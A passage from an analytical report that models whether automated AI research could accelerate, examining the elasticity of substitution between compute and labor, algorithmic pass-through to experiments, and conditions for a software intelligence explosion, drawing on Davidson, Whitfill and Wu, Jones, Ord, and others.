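| Unlimited | 5.7 | 57 | 32 | no ceiling |

A tenfold gain in A_K raises the pace at every amount of labor. Raising ρ to 0, which removes the ceiling, has no effect at today's amount of labor, but it multiplies the pace by 6.5 at a thousand times that amount and by about 180 at a million times. The gain in A_K raises the pace more than the change in ρ until labor reaches about 1,800 times today's amount.

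No single change in ρ reproduces the A_K column. No value of ρ matches it at today's labor, where every ρ gives a pace of 1, or at ten times that labor, where even perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) would reach only 5.5. Matching the column would require a ρ of 0.04 at a thousand times today's labor, −0.14 at a million times, and −0.17 for the ceiling. Setting ρ to −0.17 to match the ceiling would give a pace of 12 at a thousand times today's labor, compared with 39 in the A_K column.

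The two ρ columns also assume that the curves pivot at today's mix. Suppose instead that labor grows a thousandfold while research methods stay the same, and σ rises only afterward, with the new mix as the baseline. At that point the pace is still 4.9, and compute's share has reached 0.94. Raising ρ to −0.2 from there caps the pace at 6.6. Even with ρ = 0, another thousandfold increase in labor would bring the pace only to 7.3. To reach the paces of 10 and 32 in the table, the lab needs methods that suit the whole range of mixes between today's and the new one. A forecast that σ will rise once AI researchers are plentiful is therefore incomplete without the mix around which σ rises.

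### Choosing among methods

One explanation of why σ might rise is that people need time to discover production techniques that suit a new mix of inputs. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, proposed this to resolve a puzzle about whole economies. Most estimates put σ between capital and labor below 1, and capital's share of income has changed considerably over time. In US agriculture, it rose from about 25% in 1960 to more than 40% in the 1990s. Yet steady growth alongside ever cheaper machinery seems to require a σ of exactly 1. Jones proposed that σ is below 1 in the short run, because each technique works poorly far from the input mix it suits, and 1 in the long run, once people have found new techniques.

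Jones writes each technique's output as F(bK, aL), where b and a are the technique's own A_K and A_L in this report's notation. A high long-run σ can therefore come entirely from choosing among techniques with different values of A_K and A_L, even if labor and compute are strong complements within every technique.

Suppose, for example, that every technique available to a lab has ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5. The lab can choose a technique that makes each unit of compute go b times as far, but each researcher then counts for only 1/b as much. With today's inputs, the best choice is b = 1, and the pace is 1. With a thousand times the labor, the best b and the pace are both √1,000, or about 32. For any amount of labor L, both equal √L. This is the Cobb–Douglas curve in the last column of the table, even though the pace under any single technique would hit a ceiling as labor grows.

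If the lab has only two techniques, with b = 1 and b = 10, its pace at a thousand times today's labor is 24. Its ceiling is 57, the same as after a tenfold gain in A_K. No finite set of techniques can remove the ceiling, because the technique that gets the most out of each unit of compute always sets it.

A gain in A_K lets the lab do more with the same compute without making labor less productive, so the lab adopts it at once. A rise in σ comes from techniques that save compute by using a lot of labor, and these are worth adopting only when labor is abundant.

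### Why the long-run elasticity might equal one

Jones's explanation for why the long-run σ should be 1, rather than 0.8 or 1.5, depends on how people find techniques. In the model, each new technique is a random draw of a and b from two independent Pareto distributions. With a Pareto distribution, the chance that a record-breaking draw beats the old record by more than 5% is the same however high the old record was. This is roughly true of incomes but not of heights. As the number of techniques grows, the best output available at each input mix approaches a Cobb–Douglas function, and the two distributions determine its exponents. In a simulation with 300 techniques, the capital exponent was 0.336, close to the predicted one third.

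Jones also simulated 100 years of an economy in which every technique had a σ of 0.5. Output followed one technique's curve for a while and then jumped to another's. Capital's share fell gradually between jumps and rose at each one.

Jones calls the Pareto assumption crucial and defends it because steady growth seems to require it. This argument is reasonable for an economy that has grown steadily for more than a century, but weaker for AI research, where growth may not be steady and nobody has measured how useful methods are distributed. If methods that save a great deal of compute are rarer than a Pareto distribution implies, a lab with abundant labor could have few such methods to choose from just when it needs them.

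In Jones's model, adding techniques also raises output at every mix of inputs, including the current one. In practice, a lab whose research adds techniques would therefore probably see output rise and the elasticity of substitution change at the same time.

Davidson applies the idea to AI in his note for Forethought. If millions of human-level AI researchers arrived at once, progress might speed up only a little at first. After the lab had reorganized its work around them, ρ would be close to 0. In an economy this adjustment takes years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might complete it in days or weeks, too quickly for outsiders to notice a short run.

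That timetable looks optimistic. Jones's techniques come from research, and testing a new research method in an AI lab takes compute. To learn whether a theoretical prediction that needs little compute can replace a large training run, researchers have to do some large runs and compare the results. Thinking faster does not shorten those runs. Days or weeks may be enough to reorganize how researchers choose and check experiments, but probably not to validate methods that replace experiments.

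### Reasoning instead of running an experiment

Researchers can answer some questions about AI systems without an experiment. For example, a researcher who works out on paper that a change will make training unstable doesn't have to run it. If each new question takes fresh reasoning like this, better reasoning lets labor do more of what compute did, and σ rises. If someone instead finds a formula that anyone can apply with almost no effort, the gain belongs in A_K.

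Davidson gives an extreme example of reasoning replacing experiments, which he tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt. With infinitely many AI researchers, a lab could simulate any experiment without running it by having them do the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson says this is obviously not feasible but proves that labor can in principle replace compute completely, so a negative ρ must be wrong in the limit.

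The limit is very far away, though. A modern AI chip does roughly 10^15 operations per second. If a researcher did one operation per second, a lab with a thousand researchers and 100,000 chips could replace about one part in 10^17 of its compute this way. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling of 5.7 would hold until labor had grown by about sixteen orders of magnitude. AI researchers also run on chips, and would use far more computation to imagine the arithmetic than to do it directly. The example shows that σ cannot stay constant forever, but it provides almost no evidence about σ at a thousand or a million times today's labor.

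### How the elasticity could fall

The same mechanisms can work in reverse. Researchers may first settle the questions they can answer by reasoning, leaving those that only a training run can answer. A theory that predicts the behavior of one kind of model may fail for its successor. Small experiments may stop predicting the results of large ones. A lab may also build its software, staff and chip clusters around one way of working, which makes any other mix of inputs awkward until it rebuilds them.

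Like a rise, a fall in σ doesn't change the pace of research at the baseline, but it slows research most at a lab whose mix of labor and compute is far from the baseline. If ρ dropped from −0.4 to −1, with today's mix as the baseline, the pace with a thousand times today's labor would fall from 4.9 to 2.0 times today's. If σ started above 1 and later dropped below it, research could accelerate for a while and then hit a ceiling that wasn't visible in earlier data.

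### Lowering compute's weight

Some modellers might prefer to describe less compute-hungry research by lowering α. This is augmentation under another name. In the augmented function, compute's term is

α(A_K K)^ρ = (α × A_K^ρ) × K^ρ

so a tenfold gain in A_K at ρ = −0.4 is the same as cutting compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.20 while labor's term keeps its weight of 0.5. Every figure in the table's A_K column would come out identical.

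If the modeller insists that the weights add up to 1, she instead lowers α from 0.5 to 0.285 and raises labor's weight to 0.715. This gives the same ratio of weights but keeps today's pace at 1. It is equivalent to multiplying A_K by 4.1 and A_L by 0.41, which raises effective compute and lowers effective labor.

The equivalence also depends on ρ. At ρ = −0.2, a tenfold gain in A_K corresponds to a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.20, and at ρ = 0 the weight does not change. Embrey notes more generally that no fixed relation between weights and units holds across different elasticities. The value α = 0.3 can therefore mean quite different things in two models with different values of ρ.

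In Tadepalli's model of research tasks, AI progress looks like easier substitution because AI systems take over work that people used to do, but σ between tasks stays at 0.61. Better technology raises the research input from each unit of compute and separately shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Shrinking that share helps because the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. When AI is abundant, halving the human-only share raises the limit on output 5.9-fold, exactly as 5.9 times as many people would.

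### Sorting Davidson's reasons

Davidson gives seven reasons, in roughly increasing order of importance, for expecting a higher ρ in AI research than in economic data, though only some of them are about substitutability.

| Davidson's reason | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Estimates of ρ are messy | Nothing; it adds uncertainty |
| Long-run estimates are higher | σ |
| Estimates cover a narrow range of input mixes | Nothing; it adds uncertainty about the curve's shape |
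| Workers in the data never get smarter or faster | A_L, and perhaps A_K |
| Experiments can use compute more efficiently | A_K |
| A low ρ implies an implausibly low top speed | σ, if A_K is held fixed |
| Some routes to better AI need few large experiments | σ |

Uncertainty about ρ raises the average ceiling, because the ceiling climbs steeply as ρ approaches zero. If ρ is equally likely to be −0.2 or −0.6, the ceilings are 32 and 3.2, and their average is about 18, compared with 5.7 at the midpoint of −0.4. Uncertainty alone is no reason to move the central estimate of ρ up or down.

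The argument about smarter workers uses Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo's survey of eight AI researchers. The median guess was that replacing a staff of median employees with equally many top employees would make progress six times as fast, though eight guesses are thin evidence. If talent only raised A_L, a sixfold speedup would be impossible at ρ = −0.4 with equal shares, since the ceiling is 5.7. At ρ = −0.2, each top employee would have to count for about 100 median ones. Either ρ is higher than that, or talented researchers also get more out of each unit of compute, for example by choosing better experiments. The second explanation seems at least as natural, and it attributes part of the gain to A_K.

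The side-by-side table supports Davidson's alternative for modeling efficient experiments, which is to leave ρ unchanged and count experiments. Raising ρ would imply that today's lab gains nothing from more efficient experiments. If ρ rose as high as 0, the model would also greatly overstate the gain for a lab with unlimited labor.

The argument from multiple routes resembles Jones's choice among techniques. Davidson lists better experimental design, extrapolation from small experiments, improved scaffolding (the software around a model) and data flywheels, in which a model's output helps to train its successor. A lab will use whichever route has the most favorable ρ. This can raise the pace of progress eventually even if that route is less productive today. Suppose a route with ρ = 0 is only a tenth as productive as the main one at the current mix, and the lab must choose between them. The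 route overtakes the main one once labor has grown about 2,600-fold, and reaches 100 times today's pace at a million times today's labor. But this assumes that the route can sustain all AI progress without being exhausted, which may not be true of scaffolding, for example.

Davidson's argument from top speed mixes the two effects in its list of what trillions of superintelligent researchers could do. Stopping hopeless runs early replaces compute with labor at the existing A_K. Optimizing every layer of the software raises A_K, and takes time. If the top speed is 30 times today's pace and the shares are equal, ρ is about −0.2. But if a factor of 5 in that 30 comes from better algorithms that the researchers would develop, the top speed at today's A_K is only 6 times today's pace, and ρ is about −0.4, the value Epoch AI took from manufacturing. Anyone who infers ρ from the full 30 and then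 adds growth in A_K counts those algorithms twice.

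## What happens when research improves its own inputs

All the ceilings so far apply to a single moment. The CES function turns this month's compute and labor into this month's research effort, but doesn't include what that effort achieves. One objection to the dispute over ρ is that a static formula like this can't settle a question about feedback. Even if a million extra researchers could barely speed up a lab this month, the algorithms they found might make the same chips and researchers more productive next month.

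The objection is right that CES alone isn't enough, but it doesn't make ρ irrelevant. A model of growth still needs a rule for combining compute and labor in each period, and CES can be that rule. Whitfill and Wu use it this way:

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, F is research effort (Y in the earlier formulas), λ again allows for crowding among researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress.

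Suppose φ is 0.2 and the lab's research effort never changes. Once A has doubled, each month of work adds 15% more to A than before. But A is now twice as large, so its percentage growth rate has fallen by 43%. Dividing the equation by A gives this growth rate, which is the pace of research:

(dA/dt)/A = θA^(φ−1) F^λ

When φ is below 1, the first factor shrinks as A grows, because ideas get harder to find. The pace can rise only if research effort grows fast enough to offset this. Cunningham and colleagues say φ has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more researchers.

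AI research could be different because a higher A may increase F. Cunningham and colleagues test for this by asking how much dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%, with hardware and human staff fixed. If dA/dt rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates. If it rises by exactly 1%, A grows exponentially, and if it rises by less, progress slows.

### Progress that adds only AI labor

Once AI systems can replace human researchers, the lab's labor in Whitfill and Wu's model is

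L = H + A × K_inf/c

where H is the human staff, K_inf is the compute that runs AI systems and c is the compute each copy needs. If the lab devotes only part of K_inf to research, c is correspondingly larger. Everything except A stays fixed, so the human staff eventually becomes negligible and labor grows in proportion to A. Research compute K has no multiplier. Whether progress explodes then depends on σ.

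If σ is below 1, research effort can never exceed α^(1/ρ) × K. Once effort is close to that limit, the pace changes only through A^(φ−1), which rises only if φ is above 1. An explosion therefore requires φ > 1.

If σ equals 1, research effort is K^α × L^(1−α), so it grows as A^(1−α). The condition is φ + (1−α)λ > 1.

If σ is above 1, the labor term eventually becomes much larger than the compute term, and research effort grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if φ + λ > 1. Equivalently, the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), must be above 1, so that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency.

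With illustrative values of φ = 0.2, λ = 1 and α = 0.5, r is 1.25 and the three sums are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. Only the lab with σ above 1 therefore has an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible, though not impossible, because it would mean that a fixed human staff with a fixed stock of chips could already produce an explosion without help from AI. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible if compute and labor are substitutes (σ > 1) and implausible if they are complements (σ < 1).

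### Davidson's reply

In a forum discussion of the paper, Davidson objected that better software helps with both inputs. If it becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments and has twice as much cognitive labor. He therefore put A in front of research compute as well:

dA/dt = θA^φ × F(AK, A × K_inf/c)^λ

Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, so A can move outside the function:

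dA/dt = θA^(φ+λ) × F(K, K_inf/c)^λ

The expression left inside F is constant, so the condition for an explosion is now φ + λ > 1 whatever σ is. Davidson left out λ, which amounts to setting it at 1, so his version requires only φ > 0. In the example, φ + λ is 1.2, which meets the condition even if ρ is −0.4. The elasticity still affects how fast research runs at the start, but it no longer determines whether research accelerates.

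Davidson acknowledged that this is really an explosion in the efficiency of running AI algorithms. The lab gets more researchers of a given ability and more experiments of a given kind. He suggested that it could then assign this enormous workforce to developing superintelligence, or use its efficient algorithms in much larger training runs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) makes a similar point about economic models of this kind, and says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name. Ord sees these models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

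Another participant doubted that experiments would become cheaper as fast as cognitive labor. Davidson agreed that there was no particular reason to expect equal rates, and proposed two separate technologies. In the notation used here, they are A_K for experiments and A_L for labor, each with its own idea-difficulty exponent:

dA_K/dt = A_K^(φ_K) × F(A_K K, A_L K_inf)^λ

dA_L/dt = A_L^(φ_L) × F(A_K K, A_L K_inf)^λ

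Davidson expected an explosion as long as both exponents were above zero, again with λ at 1. Whitfill then solved the system for any λ, assuming that both technologies draw on the same research effort. When σ is below 1, the slower technology limits research effort. If labor improves more slowly, effort eventually grows in proportion to A_L, and the explosion condition is φ_L + λ > 1. If experiments improve more slowly, effort grows in proportion to A_K, and A_K must explode by itself, which requires φ_K + λ > 1. In Davidson's restatement, AI labor explodes if both sums exceed 1. It also explodes if φ_L alone exceeds 1, but that is the unrealistic case in which human researchers would suffice. When σ is above 1, only one of the sums needs to exceed 1.

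Whitfill called this an update. He wrote that if one accepts two technologies, whether labor and compute are complements or substitutes matters only when one technology explodes and the other doesn't. If the returns to research are high enough for both, an explosion follows at any σ.

Whitfill had a reservation, though, because his paper with Wu also has a version in which labs need near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with that of the largest training runs. Better algorithms increase the effective compute of experiments and training runs by the same factor, so algorithmic efficiency, A, cancels out of the number of experiments a lab can run. Whitfill suggested that a lab might avoid this by freezing the frontier, that is, by training models of a fixed capability with less and less compute. Davidson agreed that this would work, at least for a while.

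The two men now agree on the mathematics, but their disagreement has moved from σ to φ_K, the exponent for experiments. Nobody in the exchange had an estimate of φ_K, and Whitfill's result gives no reason to think it is high.

### When experiments gain only part of the benefit

The conditions given here extend Davidson's and Whitfill's reasoning to a case neither considered, in which a single stock of algorithms helps experiments only partly. The derivation is original to this report. Let A_L = A and A_K = A^η, where η measures how much general algorithmic progress improves the efficiency of experiments. If η is 0, experiments gain nothing, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. If η is 1, they gain as much as labor does, as in Davidson's reply. If η is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in A makes each unit of compute ten times as productive in experiments.

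When A rises by 1%, A_K rises by η% and A_L by 1%. Research effort then rises by the average of the two, weighted by the compute share s_K. Progress is accelerating at a given moment if

φ + λ(s_K × η + 1 − s_K) > 1

Whether research keeps accelerating depends on the long-run value of s_K. Suppose η is below 1, so that labor becomes increasingly plentiful relative to effective compute. If σ is below 1, s_K approaches 1, and only the gains to experiments count. If σ equals 1, s_K stays at α. If σ is above 1, s_K approaches 0, and only the gains to labor count. When η is above 1, labor becomes relatively scarce instead, so s_K approaches 0 if σ is below 1 and approaches 1 if σ is above 1. The table covers all these cases.

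| σ | η = 0 (Whitfill and Wu) | Any η | η = 1 (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | φ + λ·min(1, η) > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (1−α)λ > 1 | φ + λ(αη + 1−α) > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ·max(1, η) > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When compute and labor are complements and η is at most 1, the condition simplifies to

η > (1−φ)/λ = 1/r

Experiments have to gain enough from general progress to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If r is 1.25, η must be above 0.8. If r is below 1, even full pass-through (η = 1) isn't enough.

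At σ = 1 the requirement is weaker, but only slightly if compute's share is high. With r at 1.25, λ at 1 and equal shares, η must exceed 0.6. If compute's share is 0.87, the highest estimate from OpenAI's accounts, η must exceed 0.77, close to the 0.8 required when labor and compute are complements. So at σ = 1, a lab that spends most of its research budget on compute depends almost as heavily on making experiments use less compute as it would at any lower σ.

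Studies of an intelligence explosion often use the condition r > 1 by itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it for a lab that has fully automated its research. For simplicity, they leave out compute and data bottlenecks, and they discuss compute separately. The condition is sufficient if η is 1 or σ is above 1. For complements with a lower η, it is necessary but not sufficient. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, which would put the required η between 0.83 and 0.53.

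The two-technology version leads to the same result. Dividing one of Davidson's equations by the other shows that, in the long run, A_K becomes proportional to A_L^η, with

η = (1−φ_L)/(1−φ_K)

as long as both exponents are below 1. Substituting this η into φ_L + λη > 1 gives φ_K + λ > 1, which is Whitfill's condition for the case where experiments improve more slowly. The formula also gives low pass-through a concrete meaning. Ideas for cheaper experiments run out faster than ideas for cheaper labor. With φ_L at 0.2, for example, a pass-through of 0.44 means that φ_K is −0.82.

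Tadepalli finds a similar rule for a different pair of bottlenecks, the efficiency of AI labor and its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do. Whether progress accelerates depends on the slower of the two improvements. Efficiency gains stall without capability gains, and the reverse is also true because greater capability spreads a fixed amount of compute over more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, which occurs in 49% of simulations. Including compute for experiments as another complement would add a requirement, so with the other estimates unchanged, the 49% could fall but not rise.

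### A ceiling that moves

These conditions describe what happens after a great deal of progress, but a lab, or a government watching one, would also want to know about the next year or two. With unlimited labor and complements, research effort is α^(1/ρ) × A^η × K. Putting this into the equation for the pace of research shows how the speedup ceiling moves as algorithms improve:

ceiling = (ceiling today) × A^(φ−1+ηλ)

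with A equal to 1 today. The ceiling rises if η is above 1/r and falls if it is below.

The next table assumes φ = 0.2, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, so the ceiling starts at 5.7 times today's pace. It also shows how long a lab with unlimited labor would take to make each tenfold improvement in A, assuming that algorithms now improve threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite that estimate for pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. The middle value of η follows if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models, rates that they also cite.

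| η | Ceiling after A rises 10-fold | Ceiling after A rises 100-fold | Time for the first tenfold gain | Time for the next tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 13 months | 6.7 years |
| 0.44 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 7 months | 16 months |
| 1 | 9.0 | 14 | 3.6 months | 2.2 months |

At a steady threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes 25 months. Unlimited labor therefore roughly halves that time even if experiments never get cheaper. The three rows are fairly close during the first tenfold gain and diverge widely after it, so seeing research suddenly run several times faster would not show that it was going to explode.

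The row for η = 0 also supplies the missing step in Epoch AI's argument for a stall within a tenfold improvement. With φ at 0.2 and no pass-through (η = 0), the ceiling falls to today's pace once A has risen 8.7-fold, so Epoch AI's conclusion is reasonable under those assumptions. With η at 0.44, however, the ceiling stays above today's pace until A has risen about 120-fold, and with η at 1 it never falls. The early stall depends on η at least as much as on the elasticity that Epoch AI took from manufacturing.

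Labor will be limited at first, which can produce a temporary acceleration. Suppose η is 0.7, slightly too low for an explosion at r = 1.25, and the lab starts with equal labor and compute shares and AI systems doing all of its cognitive labor. At that point, a 1% rise in A increases dA/dt by 1.05%, so progress speeds up. But labor grows faster than effective compute, so the compute share rises. The acceleration ends when that share reaches two thirds, after A has risen about 320-fold.

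The pace in this example peaks only 15% above where it started, and the decline afterward is just as gradual. When A has risen a millionfold, the lab is still working at 92% of its original pace. The lab doesn't meet the condition for an explosion, but it has made its algorithms a million times more efficient on fixed hardware, at about today's rate of progress. For many practical purposes, labs slightly below and slightly above the threshold would look much the same for years.

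Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary accelerations, which they call "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. If two necessary processes each use compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the other eventually uses almost all of the compute. The same could happen with experiments. If half of an experiment's compute goes to a process that nobody can make more efficient, A_K can never exceed 2, and η drops toward zero however high it was at first. Other gains have a natural limit, such as when code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can only become twice as fast.

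Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calibration that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. For that, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though Cunningham and colleagues add that this figure has been rising. In a CES model with η below 1 and σ below 1, that rise could later reverse, because each further gain in AI labor matters less as compute's share grows.

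### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

So far, we have treated compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers as separate. But experiments and AI researchers can run on the same chips, so a lab that needs more compute for experiments can shut down some of its AI researchers and use their chips.

The ceiling is proportional to experiment compute, K, so moving chips from AI labor to experiments can raise it at most by the ratio of total compute to experiment compute. That limit is a factor of 2 if the lab initially splits its chips equally between the two, and 1.11 if AI labor uses only 10% of them. The lab can't quite reach either limit, because it must keep some chips for the AI labor that designs the experiments.

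For a lab that chooses the best split between the two uses, the rule for minimizing costs from earlier gives

K/K_inf = [α/(1−α)]^σ × (A_L/A_K)^(1−σ)

because a chip costs the same in either use. Suppose the lab starts with equal shares and ρ = −0.4, and its AI researchers then become 1,000 times as efficient while experiments don't improve. With the old split, the pace is 4.9 times today's. The best split now puts 88% of the chips on experiments, and the pace is 7.2. Reallocation has made the lab about 48% faster, and no further reallocation could take it past 11.3, which is twice the original ceiling. If experiments had also become 1,000 times as efficient, the best split would still be half and half, and research effort would be 1,000 times today's.

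Labor-augmenting progress can therefore ease a compute bottleneck indirectly, by freeing chips that AI researchers no longer need. But a one-off gain of this kind leaves the exponents in the explosion conditions unchanged, as does taking chips from customers or from the lab's final training runs. Such transfers delay the bottleneck, but not by much at η = 0. In the first row of the table above, the ceiling after a tenfold gain in A is 0.9. Doubling K raises it to 1.8, and a further 2.4-fold gain in A brings it back to 0.9.

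The more compute a lab uses to run AI systems for research, the more it could later move to experiments. Outsiders can't tell how large this reserve is. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute labs use this way.

### The minimum time per generation

When the exponent on A is above 1, the growth equation makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally expects this. The usual view is that the equation fits for a while and then breaks down as some other limit takes over. Ord thinks others have neglected one such limit, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time.

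A differential equation treats feedback as continuous, as though an improvement could help with research the moment it is discovered. In practice, a lab has to find the improvement, build it into a new AI system and put that system to work. If each round of this process takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite throughout that period.

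Ord shows that A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If the first generation takes half a year, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, and so on, the total is one year. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total has no limit. How much each generation adds to A matters far less. Adding just 1 every generation is enough if the total time is finite, but no rate of improvement per generation is enough if the total time is infinite.

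Growth can still be very fast when generation time has a lower limit. The lab in the last row of the table has η = 1, unlimited labor and a ceiling of 5.7. In continuous time, its A would become infinite in just under ten months. If the lab can use its improvements only once every three months, A instead rises about 96-fold in one year and about 330,000-fold in two. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the curve has no vertical asymptote. Ord regards growth of this kind as the default outcome of a strong feedback loop, whereas in standard models that raise A to a fixed power, increasing that power takes growth directly from exponential to infinite in finite time.

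Training runs are the most obvious limit on how short the loop can be, and Chan and colleagues say they can take three months or more. In their illustration of an explosion, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. The third doubling would then take 2.6 months, less time than such a training run. A single generation can bring several doublings, so this pace is still possible, but the lab would have to make larger improvements per generation or find a shorter loop. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could keep improving the same model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to reach a given capability with less training. They consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

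Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps with this limit only if the lab uses the savings to finish experiments sooner. With a tenfold gain in A_K, the lab could run the same number of experiments and finish each one sooner, or it could run ten times as many at once, each taking as long as before. The second option does not shorten the generation time, but in the CES function, both are the same increase in effective compute.

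Some loops are very short. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, for example, but Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would first speed up as AI systems replaced people and generation times fell toward a minimum. If each generation then improved A by a constant proportion, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, until A leveled off near some upper limit.

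## How far algorithmic progress makes experiments cheaper

If a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency (A), the number of experiments it can run depends on what its researchers hold constant. If each experiment has to produce a model as capable as before, it needs half the compute, so A_K doubles and the pass-through η is 1. If researchers keep the compute per experiment the same, their models improve but they run no more experiments, and η is 0. η is also 0 if each experiment must use a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute and that run's compute stays the same.

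The right choice depends on the research question. A researcher comparing two ways of filtering training text needs a model just good enough to show the difference, and that threshold need not rise as the lab's best models improve. But a researcher trying to stop very large models from becoming unstable has to train large models. A lab's η is therefore an average over the questions it works on.

Most experiments use compute to train models, whereas an AI researcher is a trained model that the lab runs. A technique that halves the compute needed to run a trained model doubles the number of AI researchers a lab can run on the same hardware, but does little to reduce the compute used in training experiments. This gap could narrow if more experiments consist of running models to produce data.

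### The cost of matching GPT-2

The best-known evidence for a high η is the fall in the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues say the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which works out to about 2.5-fold a year, but they give no source for the 700-fold figure.

The closest published figure comes from Andrej Karpathy, who runs nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, for about $43,000. He could now beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks by training a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips for 3.04 hours, for about $73. He called this a 600-fold reduction in cost.

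That fall is in dollars, and much of it comes from hardware. Chip-hours fell about 220-fold, from 5,376 on TPU v3s to 24 on H100s, but an H100 is much faster than a TPU v3. If it did five times as much work per hour, the computation would have fallen only 44-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. Project documentation hosted by Mintlify credits advances "across the entire stack", not just algorithms. The performance measures also differ, since Karpathy's target is a benchmark score and Cunningham and colleagues refer to prediction error.

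If the 700-fold figure also includes gains from better chips, it can't serve as an estimate of A_K, because those gains already count as more compute in K and would be counted twice. Still, the GPT-2 record shows that people can keep reducing the cost of making the same small model for years, which is what a fixed-capability experiment requires.

### Experiments that track the frontier

Whitfill and Wu consider the opposite case, in which larger frontier models require larger experiments. They define the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run as

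E = x × K_res/K_train

where K_res is research compute (K in the earlier formulas) and K_train is the compute for training frontier models. The ratio is the number of full-size training runs that the research compute would cover. The factor x, which is at least 1, allows for learning from smaller runs. If research and training compute are equal, the lab can run one full-size experiment. If it can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000 and it can run a thousand.

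Algorithmic efficiency cancels out of this ratio, and E falls as training runs grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year and the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. If research compute grows with the stock of chips and x stays the same, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run falls by 18–34% a year.

The count also depends heavily on what K_train includes. Whitfill and Wu assume a 1:3 ratio of research to training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But the final training runs for OpenAI's released models used only about a tenth of its research and development compute that year. If K_train includes only those runs, the ratio is 9:1, which gives 27 times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate from frontier experiments could be badly wrong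 if the ratio changes.

Because x multiplies research compute, raising x has the same effect as raising A_K. A formula that predicts a large run's results from a few small ones is therefore compute-augmenting progress, whereas spending weeks analyzing each small run substitutes labor for compute. However large x is, it affects whether research accelerates in the long run only if it keeps growing.

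Real experiments probably fall between fixed capability and a fixed fraction of the frontier. Suppose the effective compute an experiment needs grows as the frontier run's effective compute raised to a power ω. The number of experiments is then proportional to

A × K_res / (A × K_train)^ω

With hardware fixed, the number of experiments a lab can run grows as A^(1−ω), so η = 1 − ω. The value of ω is 0 if experiments are held at a fixed capability and 1 if they must grow in proportion to the frontier run. At ω = 0.5, a hundredfold gain in A makes the frontier run 100 times as large in effective compute, experiments must be 10 times as large, and the lab can run 10 times as many. When the returns to research are 1.25, the growth condition for complements requires η above 0.8, so ω must be below 0.2. Experiments could then grow only 1.6-fold for every tenfold increase in the frontier run.

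### Progress that depends on scale

Experiments may gain less from new algorithms than frontier training runs do, even if they never have to keep up with the frontier in scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the well-known improvements of the past decade save as much compute in small training runs as in large ones. An earlier estimate based on published models put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

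The experiments began with ablations, in which a researcher swaps out one component of a model and measures how much more compute the altered version needs to reach the same error. The model was a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
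| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05-fold |

These savings don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the results of reversing each one separately implied 3.55 times. Reversing changes one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed, because an older component may work worse in a modern model than it did in the model it was designed for.

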